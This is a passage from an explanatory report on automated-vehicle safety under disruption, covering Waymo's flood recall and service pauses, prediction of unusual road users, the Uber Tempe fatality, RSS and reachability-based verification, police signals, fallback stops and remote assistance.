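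The weather service had two flash flood warnings in effect around San Antonio that day, both with a "considerable" threat level, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. It is unclear how long before the incident they took effect.

Waymo restricted its operations the same day, 20 April, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. On 24 April, its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles with the fifth- or sixth-generation system that could drive without a human driver. Waymo had already applied the restrictions to all of these cars, so the recall did not itself take them off the road. The company was still developing a final remedy.

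Waymo defined the defect narrowly, saying that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. Its filing gave no cause. The software may have underestimated the water's depth, lacked a rule for stopping, or given too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road.

A simple calculation shows how the danger of stopping could matter. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, L the harm from driving into deep water and C the harm from stopping for shallow water. Stopping is better when

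p > C / (C + L).

If L is 1,000 times C, the car should stop whenever p exceeds about 0.1%. On a fast road, a driver behind may hit a car that stops unexpectedly. If that risk makes C ten times as large, the threshold rises to about 1%. A planner could therefore stop for a pool it is unsure about on a side street and continue through an identical one on a main road. Waymo has not said whether its planner makes such a comparison.

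Slowing down helps against late detection, poor grip and hidden pedestrians, but much less against deep water. A car that weighs 2,200 kg and is 4.7 metres long and 1.9 metres wide floats when it displaces 2.2 cubic metres of water, which happens when the water reaches about 25 cm above its floor. If the floor is 15 cm above the road, the car begins to float in roughly 40 cm of water, however slowly it entered, unless enough water leaks in. The tyres lose grip before that, and a current can push the car sideways. A lower speed helps mainly by giving the car more time to stop at the edge or turn round.

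### Atlanta, and the pauses in May

The restrictions failed a month later. On 20 May, a sudden storm flooded streets in Atlanta, and an empty Waymo car became stuck. According to Waymo, this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before the company's own operational triggers could take effect (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*). Restrictions based on weather information can't protect a car if the street floods before that information arrives.

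A passenger's trip in the same storm shows several different failures. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, got stuck three times on her commute, which took two and a half hours instead of the usual 20 minutes. The car first tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, by her account, it entered a flooded road at normal speed and stopped for 5 to 10 minutes before getting out on its own. Finally, under a bridge, it chose the lane with more water while cars in the other lane were getting through more easily.

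This account comes from one passenger and does not include the car's data. If it is accurate, the entry at normal speed was a different failure from the one in San Antonio, because the car either did not detect the water or did not treat it as dangerous. The car park incident suggests another gap, since software that chooses where to pull over also has to check for water there. Under the bridge, the other cars' progress gave a clue to the water's depth, but the Waymo car did not use it successfully.

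Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. San Antonio had been without service since late April, and AccuWeather also lists Nashville, for a total of six cities. Waymo resumed service in some of them within days.

### Has the final remedy held?

It is unclear whether a final remedy exists for the flood recall. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report. Waymo described its software remedy for the first freeway construction-zone recall in a report to NHTSA. No equivalent description has been found for the flood recall, though Waymo may have filed one.

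Waymo did change its software. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports alerts that react faster to heavy rain and updates that improve how cars detect floodwater and adjust their navigation. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that passenger service in the city resumed in September and opened to all riders on 14 October. These updates may be the final remedy or only part of it.

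Heavy rain in San Francisco on 18 November then caused more problems for Waymo's cars. One temporarily blocked a flooded intersection and another stood disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Waymo paused service at around 11 a.m. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that another car idled in the middle of a road and instructed its rider to stay inside.

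Some of these cars may have avoided the San Antonio failure by refusing to drive through water, and obstructed traffic instead. Others may have driven in and stalled. The reports do not establish which happened in each case, so they show only that Waymo's cars could not yet handle a flooded city without disrupting traffic, not that the original defect has returned. A record of how many flooded roads the cars had met since September, and what they did at each, would be far better evidence about the remedy than the number of incidents in the news.

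Waymo paused its Bay Area service again on 23 November, this time before a forecast storm. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the pause began at 4 a.m. and that the company did not say when it would end.

### Narrowing, adapting or retraining

Narrowing the domain is the fastest remedy a company can apply to a whole fleet. Waymo did it within a day, before it had a software fix. But riders lose service, and in San Antonio they lost it for almost five months. Even with a good warning rule, a company that wants to miss fewer floods has to pause service more often. In a hypothetical city with dangerous flooding on 5 days a year, alerts might cover 25 days, including 4 of those 5. A company that paused on every alert would lose about 7% of its service days, 21 of them unnecessarily, and would still have cars on the road during one flood.

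Pauses also move risk elsewhere, because some passengers will drive themselves through the same storm. The fleet's crash record may therefore improve more than safety in the city does. In Transport Topics, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, called the May pause responsible but said a robotaxi service must eventually cope with bad weather, because "the world also needs to function in inclement weather." Parked cars don't collect the additional data that Smith expects Waymo to need on these situations, which would probably come from a lot of driving or supervised manual driving.

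Adapting behaviour at run time keeps the service going and can protect the first car to arrive. The car can slow down in smoke, leave larger gaps on a slippery road or turn round at a flood. It has to detect the change and have a suitable response, which the San Antonio car lacked. Excessive caution can also block traffic. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin did so at water that human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble, according to witnesses in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. Copying those drivers would have worked there, but a low car that follows a tall pickup truck into a flood may not get out.

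Retraining can turn a new condition into a routine one, so the car no longer needs to stop or crawl. But collecting examples, training the model and testing it take time, so retraining can't help during a sudden change. It can also make the model worse at conditions it already handled. A network trained further on only winter scenes may get worse at summer ones, so developers usually mix old examples with the new. A model that has learned to stop for floods may also start to stop for wet asphalt.

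Waymo's school bus failures, which followed a software release in August 2025, show that updates can introduce errors, although that release was not a response to a changed environment. Developers can replay recorded trips with the new software to check whether it has lost any abilities, but only in situations they have recorded. Rare new errors take much longer to rule out. By the rule of three, showing that an update causes a particular type of failure less than once in 10 million miles requires 30 million miles without that failure. At Waymo's mid-2026 pace, the whole fleet would need about two months to drive that far, with no software changes during that time.

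The time scale of a change largely determines which remedy can come first. In a sudden flood, the car has to rely on its existing responses until the company can restrict service in the area. A map correction may be enough for a new road layout, and a lasting change in local driving habits can justify retraining. When the change is seasonal, a company can limit service until it has finished testing. Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026 and, according to the Los Angeles Times, was still testing its cars in snow in late November.

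## Road users who behave unpredictably

People can change a traffic situation much faster than snow or floodwater can. A driver may swerve within a second, so an automated car often has to commit to a path before it knows what others will do. It relies on expectations about them, which come either from recorded traffic or from limits that engineers have written down. Unusual behaviour can defeat both, though often in different ways:

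| Behaviour | Example | Prediction learned from recordings | Limits based on traffic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but legal | A driver brakes hard for a deer | Few examples | Covered |
| Illegal but common | A driver exceeds the speed limit by 10 km/h | Many examples | Covered only if engineers widen the limits |
| Possible but unforeseen by the developers | A passenger jumps out of a moving car | Probably no examples | Covered only by luck |
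| Lawful but outside the usual rules | An officer waves traffic through a red light | Few examples | The limits describe the wrong rules |

### Several weighted futures

Most prediction software is a neural network trained on recorded traffic. It takes in each road user's recent movements, along with nearby lanes and traffic lights, and predicts several possible paths for the next few seconds, each with a probability. A network trained to minimise its average error with only one path may predict that drivers at a T-junction go straight ahead and off the road if half of them turn left and half turn right.

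As with the rare disruptions discussed earlier, training does little to correct the network's errors about unusual behaviour. Suppose that 30% of drivers at a junction turn right and 1 in 10,000 makes a U-turn. A common training method assigns each recorded driver a loss of −ln q, where q is the probability the network gave to what the driver did. If the network estimates 35% for the right turn, the average loss rises by 0.0056. If it gives the U-turn a probability of one in a million, which is a hundred times too low, the average loss rises by only 0.00036. The error about the right turn therefore raises the average loss about 16 times as much as the error about the U-turn.

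If the network can produce only six paths, the U-turn may not be among them. The planner may also ignore unlikely paths to avoid constant braking. If it ignores paths with a combined probability of 0.5% per encounter, road users will take one of those paths about 500 times in 100,000 encounters, even if the predicted probabilities are accurate. Most of those 500 encounters will end harmlessly.

### The death in Tempe

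On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (20 m/s), with a human operator on board to supervise. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence of events in its 2019 report.

The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, when she was more than 100 metres away. With a half-second reaction and braking of 6 m/s², a car travelling at its speed needs about 43 metres to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle, and each time it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It sometimes predicted that she would stay still and sometimes that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, but never that she would cross in front of the car.

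Her positions alone contained most of the necessary information. A person crossing at a walking pace of 1.4 m/s covers about 4 metres in three seconds, which is more than the width of a typical lane. Software that extrapolates the motion of every tracked object, whatever its label, has a good chance of noticing such a crossing.

Other design decisions made the failure worse. The NTSB found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because of false alarms. The agency determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so this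 was a neglected hazard rather than an unknown unknown to anyone who designs for city streets.

### A safe following distance

Engineers can rely less on probabilities by assuming limits on what other road users will do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, take this approach in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, which proposes a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS expresses the legal duty of care mathematically, on the principle that the car should never cause an accident and should compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. Its rules cover following, cutting in, right of way and limited visibility, and require the car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

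For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind, w the speed of the car ahead and ρ the response time. The car behind may accelerate by up to a during the response time, and then brakes by at least b. The car ahead brakes by at most B.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², braking of 4 m/s² behind and braking of 8 m/s² ahead. Then

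d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres,

which is close to the two-second gap that many driving instructors teach.

When the distance falls below d, the situation counts as dangerous, and the car behind must make the proper response, which is to brake at b or harder once its response time is over. The proof that the rear car never hits the car ahead is by induction. The rear car starts to drive only when the situation is not dangerous. Whenever the situation becomes dangerous, the distance is just large enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The response ends with the car either at a safe distance or stopped, so the same argument applies next time. Among many vehicles, the car calculates a limit on its acceleration for each one and obeys the strictest.

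*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about systems that combine software decisions with physical movement, to check the part of RSS that concerns motion along the lane. The proof shows that cars obeying the model do not collide. It also covers code generated from the model, so engineers can compare a simulated car with the proven version. The proof assumes limits on how drivers behave, and no theorem can show that real drivers stay within them.

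### When the car ahead stops dead

The proof fails if the car ahead hits a fallen tree and stops almost instantly. The formula's last term, the 25 metres the car ahead was expected to cover while braking, then disappears, and the safe distance grows to 65.4 metres.

A car that had kept 40.4 metres, accelerated during its response time and braked at only 4 m/s² would hit the wreck at 51 km/h. Most cars can brake harder than that on a dry road. If the car instead held its speed for half a second and then braked at 8 m/s², it would stop 5 metres short of the wreck. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², it would still hit the wreck at 35 km/h.

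The difference between 4 and 8 m/s² therefore provides a safety margin against behaviour the model doesn't cover, but a developer can remove this margin without breaking the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that b can be larger for an automated car, because it can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. Setting b to 8 m/s² reduces the required distance to 12.8 metres. The proof still holds, but if the car ahead stops instantly, the car behind could hit it at 72 km/h.

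Always keeping a gap of 65 metres would protect the car whatever had stopped the one in front, including causes nobody had thought of, but fewer cars would fit on the road. If cars are 4.7 metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,600 cars an hour with gaps of 40.4 metres and about 1,030 with gaps of 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss this extreme, in which B is infinite and the car treats every vehicle ahead as if it stood still. They reject it because traffic could not flow normally, and argue that regulators should set reasonable values.

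The designers therefore knew about the risk from the missing 25 metres and accepted it. "Reasonably foreseeable" here marks the limit of the developer's duty to prevent a collision, and some events that people can foresee fall outside that limit.

### Who sets the assumptions

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must contain. Depending on the scenario, these include how hard the vehicle ahead might brake and how fast a pedestrian might move. The standard does not set numerical values for them. In the example above, a developer who assumes that cars ahead brake at no more than 6 m/s² needs only 32 metres. Two developers can therefore address the same list and keep different distances, but the standard lets an assessor see each assumption and challenge it.

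UN Regulation 157 does give numbers for one type of level 3 system, which keeps a car in its lane on motorway-like roads. It requires the system not to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. When another vehicle cuts in, the system has to avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v_rel is the difference in speed in metres per second. This corresponds to a reaction time of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s². The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

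With a speed difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the limit is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. The requirement does not apply if a driver cuts in at 10 metres, although the same reaction and braking would reduce the speed difference at impact to about 17 km/h. A test at the limit shows whether a system complies with the rule, but to measure resilience, testers would also have to record how much harm the system does when drivers cut in closer than that.

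### Every position another road user could reach

Set-based prediction is more general than RSS, which gives a separate formula for each type of encounter. The software calculates every position another road user could reach at each future moment, given limits on speed, acceleration and permitted behaviour. The car's path has to avoid all these positions.

If a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s², its possible positions span 5 metres after one second (7.5 to 12.5 metres ahead) and 20 metres after two (10 to 30 metres ahead). With steering and several vehicles, the possible positions soon fill the road. TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a university press release, reports that software from Matthias Althoff's group calculates three to six seconds ahead. To save time, it uses simplified models that can move more freely than real cars and people.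 The calculated sets of positions may therefore be too large, but they cover every movement that the assumptions allow.

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) had already demonstrated the principle in test drives. However, large sets can leave the car with no acceptable path. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff) addresses this by combining the sets with an emergency plan.

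An ordinary planner first proposes a comfortable path based on what others will probably do. The safety software compares that path with the full sets and finds the last moment at which the car could still escape by braking or swerving. From that moment, it plans an emergency manoeuvre that ends with the car in a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place. The car may drive only the checked first part of the proposed path, followed by the emergency manoeuvre.

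Soon afterwards, the software repeats the calculation. If it finds a new safe combination, the car continues without carrying out the old emergency manoeuvre. If it doesn't, the previous combination is still valid. The car begins at a standstill, so it has a safe plan from the start and at every later step.

This arrangement places few demands on the ordinary planner. Pek and Althoff exclude machine learning from the emergency planner because it must be auditable and always finish on time, but a learned model can propose the intended path. *SanDRA* (2025) places similar checks around a large language model that makes driving decisions. *SanDRA* uses the most likely predictions to account for interaction with other traffic and the full sets to ensure safety.

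### Tests of the emergency plans

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) present a method in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* that aims for "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. In tests on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic, the car followed only safe paths, even with a planner that took no account of other road users. TUM reports that the evaluation used simulations based on drives in Munich. The claim that the method could drastically reduce accidents is therefore inferred from these tests rather than from a measured fall in crashes.

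Pek and Althoff also ran 127 experiments with a BMW test car, which remained safe in all of them. In one, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and weaved from side to side while a foam dummy of a car stood in the lane. The safety software let the planner drive until the last safe moment, then stopped the car in front of the dummy. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the test car swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the software simulated the movement of a stationary foam pedestrian, and the car changed lanes to avoid the predicted crossing.

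Constant intervention would make the method useless, so the tests also included ordinary traffic. A person drove a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times, and the software later checked the recorded driving. On the drive with the most interventions, it verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations as safe and would have used an emergency manoeuvre in the other 101 (1.64%).

The reported percentages imply that 47 of the 101 interventions were justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely. Of the 54 unnecessary interventions, 14 occurred because the calculation failed, 7 came from a single vehicle that had left the mapped area, and 33 arose because the software did not include right-of-way rules. In one case, the car was turning right and the software had to assume that an oncoming vehicle might turn left into the same road. The longest unnecessary intervention lasted 1.75 seconds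 and would have slowed the car by 30%. Nobody tested how drivers behind would have reacted, since the software only analysed recordings.

### What the guarantee requires

The mathematical guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. One assumption is that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view. The earlier examples of fog, filtered echoes and missed objects make this doubtful. Another is that the car's brakes, steering and map match the model closely enough for the safety margins to cover any difference.

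The limits assumed for other people's movement matter just as much. In the driving experiments, the software assumed that pedestrians accelerate by at most 0.6 m/s² and never move faster than 2 m/s. A child running at 3 m/s, like the one between parked cars in the earlier example, can leave the calculated set. Higher limits would include the child but enlarge the set around every adult waiting at the kerb.

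Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their own guarantee similarly depends on others following traffic rules. The prediction can adjust when a road user misbehaves, but this helps only if enough time remains to respond once the misbehaviour is visible. Adding the missing right-of-way rules would remove many unnecessary interventions, but the guarantee would then also depend on others giving way.

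They see an advantage in being able to show, after a collision, that someone else broke the rules. This helps determine who was responsible. But resilience requires low harm, and a legally blameless car can still be in a crash that it could have made less severe.

### Caution without standing still

An automated car cannot guarantee safety by dropping the legal limits on what it expects of other road users and preparing for anything physically possible. On a two-lane road, two cars often pass with about 1.5 metres between them. If the oncoming car steers across with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², it covers that distance in 0.87 seconds. At 50 km/h each, the cars approach each other by 24 metres in that time, so braking cannot reliably prevent a crash. Even a stationary car isn't safe from a driver who aims at it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that absolute safety would require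 the car to stay in the car park.

Contingency planning reduces unnecessary braking by delaying the decision to brake. Suppose a driver is waiting in a side road 40 metres ahead and may pull out. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 23 metres to stop, so it can watch for 1.2 seconds before it has to decide whether to brake. At 40 km/h, it needs only 16 metres and can watch for 2.2 seconds. The planner prepares one path for each outcome, and both paths start the same way so that the car can still take either. But if the other driver is still waiting when the time runs out, the car has to brake or continue on the assumption that they will stay put. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes learning the sets of positions other road users could reach while the car is driving, which could allow less cautious plans than fixed worst-case limits.

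Another option is to estimate what people intend. Trapp argues that human drivers do this and consider what they could do if they are wrong, so they can drive smoothly without always keeping a worst-case distance. His slides show the braking distance falling from 24.1 to 9.6 metres, which matches a car braking from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² and at 10 m/s². If that is how he calculated the figures, the gain comes from replacing comfortable braking with the hardest possible braking, and estimating intent helps keep such braking rare. Braking at 10 m/s² also needs more grip than dry asphalt provides at the friction coefficient of 0.8 given earlier, which allows about 8 m/s² and a braking distance of 12 metres.

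Trapp would therefore leave intent estimation to the counter-player described earlier, outside the safety-critical software. If the counter-player's estimate of a pedestrian's intent is wrong, the safety player should still prevent a collision by braking uncomfortably hard, provided its own limits are realistic.

### Measuring surprise

A car could also keep normal margins around people who behave as expected and larger ones around people who do not. This requires a measure of surprise. A simple one is

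surprise = −log₂ p,

where p is the probability that the software had given to what it then observed. If it expected a driver to go straight on with a probability of 90%, going straight produces 0.15 bits of surprise. A stop that it expected with a probability of 1% produces 6.6 bits.

This measure can mislead when many outcomes are about equally likely. If a pedestrian in a square could walk to any of 100 places, each has a probability of 1%, and even an ordinary step produces 6.6 bits. Comparing the observed outcome with the most likely one corrects this:

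corrected surprise = log₂(p_max / p).

The pedestrian's step now scores 0, and the driver's unexpected stop scores 6.5.

Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes the software's estimate. Suppose the software gives a pedestrian at the kerb a 5% chance of crossing, then observes a movement that is ten times as likely from someone about to cross. The chance rises to 34%, and a second such movement raises it to 84%. The change in the estimate, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0.61 bits for the first movement and 0.75 bits for the second. The car can begin to slow down after the first movement.

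*Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (2022), by Engström and colleagues at Waymo, uses surprise to explain human reactions. A laboratory test can measure response time from the moment a light comes on, but a conflict on the road often develops gradually. The study therefore measures from the point at which events begin to contradict what the driver expected. It found that drivers responded later when the contradictory evidence built up more slowly. The framework gives a fairer standard for judging how quickly an automated car reacts, but it does not by itself determine how much distance the car should keep.

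Larger margins also take time to establish. If the car ahead starts to weave, a car following 2 m/s slower than the car ahead needs more than 12 seconds to increase its distance from 40 to 65 metres. An erratic driver may give that much warning, but a car that suddenly hits a fallen tree gives none. A surprise score can also rise because of a brief sensor error in someone's position, and it can stay low if the predictor assigns some probability to almost everything. Developers would have to measure how often the score rises before real conflicts and how often it gives false alarms, as they do for novelty detectors.

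### An officer in the intersection

The movements of police officers and road workers are often easy to predict, but their signals change what other road users, including the automated car, are allowed to do. A car that uses traffic lights to determine which movements are legal can get them wrong when an officer is directing traffic.

Waymo's cars can yield to officers directing traffic. In January 2026, one in Los Angeles slowed for an officer at a green light, according to a crash report filed with NHTSA (2026). A collision involving an SUV followed, with property damage but no reported injuries. Obeying an officer at a green light can surprise drivers who are watching the light.

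According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which summarises the company's recall filing, a Waymo car stopped on 8 May 2026 when an officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times also reports that the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view.

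The car had evidently recognised the officer's signal in May, but it did not stay stopped once the officer was out of view. It also needed to keep treating the instruction as valid, so a better detector of hand signals would not have been enough. Uber's software had similarly discarded useful information when it changed Herzberg's label.

Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, about six months after the collision. It recalled 4,488 vehicles for the problem on 19 November. The published accounts do not explain how the new software decides when an instruction has ended.

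### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On the day Waymo completed that update, one of its cars tried to pass a police traffic break on a freeway near San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow or hold back all the traffic behind them, often by weaving across every lane, so that crews can work on the road ahead. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that California Highway Patrol officers were clearing debris on northbound Interstate 280.

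In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a video in which the Waymo edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitates, and an officer then steers into the gap. Rivers adds that the car briefly used the shoulder. It then stayed behind the patrol cars with the other traffic. Nobody reported a collision.

The incident contributed to California's ban on driverless Waymo cars on freeways, but its technical cause is unclear. The software may not have recognised the patrol cars as police, or it may have recognised them but treated them as slow vehicles to overtake. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that automated cars can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context". His comment is consistent with the second explanation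 but doesn't prove it. A check for collisions alone would not have kept the car back, because a gap can be wide enough to drive through and still be closed to traffic.

Human drivers also meet unknown unknowns. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that he had never heard of a traffic break when he moved to California. The first time he saw police cars swerving ahead with their lights on, he was confused, so he slowed down and stayed behind them, and this general response was enough.

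Hogan nevertheless expects robotaxi companies to solve such situations one recall at a time. This find-and-fix approach has the limits described earlier. The hand-signal update concerned intersections, so even a perfect version might not have helped on the freeway. A broader rule could require the car to stay behind any moving police vehicle that has its lights on and is holding back traffic, until an officer waves it past or the police leave. The car would still have to distinguish a traffic break from a patrol car parked beside an accident, which drivers should usually pass slowly, leaving plenty of room.

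According to CBS News, California will consider reopening its freeways to Waymo once the company provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Repeating the Interstate 280 scene would be a weak test, because Waymo has probably studied it closely. Testers could instead vary the number of patrol cars, block the car's view of an officer halfway through a signal, or have the police leave without waving anyone on. In the last case, a car that waits for a signal to proceed would still be stopped in the lane after the other traffic had gone.

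## Stopping safely and calling for human help

A car still waiting in its lane after the police have left has no specific measure for what to do next. It can still use a general one, either moving to a minimal risk condition or asking a person for help. Neither requires the software to identify the cause of the trouble, so both can work against an unknown unknown, provided that the car stops somewhere safe and someone answers the request for help.

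### The doer and the checker

Engineers often build the first measure as a doer/checker design. The doer is the main driving software, including its large learned models. The checker is a much simpler program that could not drive a passenger anywhere but can stop the car. Ideally, it has its own sensors, computer and power supply. The two programs work in a repeating cycle:

1. The doer proposes a path for the next few seconds, with a stopping manoeuvre at the end.
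2. The checker tests the proposal against a few conditions. For example, the path must arrive on time, be physically possible and stay clear of everything solid that the checker's own sensors detect.
3. If the proposal passes, the car drives the first part of the path and stores the stopping manoeuvre.
4. If the proposal fails, or none arrives, the car slows down or carries out the last stored manoeuvre.

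Pek and Althoff's verified emergency plans follow a similar pattern. Engineers can apply the strictest requirements to the small checker and accept that the doer will sometimes be wrong, whatever the cause.

Suppose the doer proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours and the checker misses 1 in 1,000 of those paths. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million hours. If 2% of the dangerous paths have a cause that also makes the checker miss them, one gets through about every 480,000 hours. Even a checker that caught all the others would only raise this interval to 500,000 hours.

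Separate sensors remove some of these shared blind spots, such as glare in a camera. Others come from the engineers, who may give both programs the same map or the same definition of an obstacle. A checker that tests only for solid objects could approve a path into deep water, a closed freeway lane or the gap beside a patrol car.

### Where the car comes to rest

The fallback's options depend on what still works:

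| Response | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and continue | Nearly everything | The car stays in the hazard |
| Pull over | Steering, and perception ahead and to the side | Hitting someone beside the car, or choosing a bad spot |
| Stop gently in the lane | Brakes, steering and a stretch of road known to be free | A rear-end collision, or a blocked road |
| Brake hard | Brakes | A rear-end collision |

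A car with the most serious failures may therefore have to stop where it is most exposed. On a freeway with a 65 mph limit, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 114 metres to stop. If a bend hides a stopped robotaxi until the driver is 80 metres away, the driver hits it at about 45 mph.

Some places are unsuitable for stopping at any speed, so the fallback needs information about where they are, even though it doesn't need to identify what went wrong. Suppose the checker orders a gentle stop at 2 m/s² when a car travelling at 50 km/h is 45 metres from a railway crossing. The car's front would end up about 3 metres past the edge of the crossing. Braking at 3 m/s² would stop it 13 metres short.

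When Waymo applied to expand its service, San Diego's transit agency warned that cars could shut down on trolley tracks. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff at California's Public Utilities Commission found the protest outside their authority because road safety is a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). They approved the expansion on 14 August.

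The definition of a minimal risk condition may also be too permissive. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith says he has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of automation. In his view, a car that waits for help by pausing in an active lane in a way a human driver would not is arguably level 3 rather than level 4.

Stopped cars also delay emergency services. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car froze across a street in Austin and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. The ambulance had to reverse out and take another route.

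### The Cruise collision

Pulling over can be worse than staying put. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Koopman and Widen recount that the robotaxi braked aggressively but struck her. After stopping, it lost track of her and pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath. According to the DMV, it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph.

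According to both Cruise's recall report to NHTSA and the investigation Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to move the car out of traffic instead of keeping it stationary. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change this response.

Pulling over is reasonable after another car has scraped the door, but dangerous when a person may be under the car. Choosing the right fallback therefore depended on diagnosing the collision correctly, and the diagnosis was wrong. A safer default is to stay still after any collision until someone has established where everybody is, although some cars with minor scrapes will then block a lane for longer than necessary.

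Koopman and Widen write that Cruise tried to present the event as an unforeseeable freak accident. The full sequence was unusual, but any driver could have foreseen that a person might be under the car after a collision. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that regulators withdrew Cruise's permit and the company eventually ceased operations.

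### Four conditions for remote assistance

Once a car has stopped, a person may be able to tell it remotely what to do next. Koopman argues that this assistance can make the service safe enough only if four conditions hold.

The car has to detect when it needs human help. Novelty alarms will miss some of these cases, and a car that misreads a scene with high confidence will not call for help.

The helper also has to understand the scene, and a live picture may not be enough. Koopman's examples are a "road closed" sign the car passed a quarter mile back, and a person on the ground who may have been struck or tripped. After the Cruise car first stopped, a helper would have needed to see what happened in the preceding seconds.

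Third, the helper needs enough time and authority to solve the problem. Koopman estimates that a helper can need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complex scene. Helpers' authority varies between companies. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told US senator Edward Markey that its helpers can advise a truck but cannot drive it. Tesla's helpers can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), a critical report based on answers from seven companies. At Waymo, only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car, according to *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (The Star, 2026).

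The senator's office also collected figures for latency, the delay in the connection between car and helper. Waymo gave an average of 150 milliseconds for its US helpers and 250 for those overseas. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds on average and 500 at worst, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has identified a comparable limit for remote advice. When a car is standing still, a quarter of a second matters much less than the time a helper takes to answer. If the answer takes ten seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 14 metres in that time, so the car has to check the scene again before acting on the answer.

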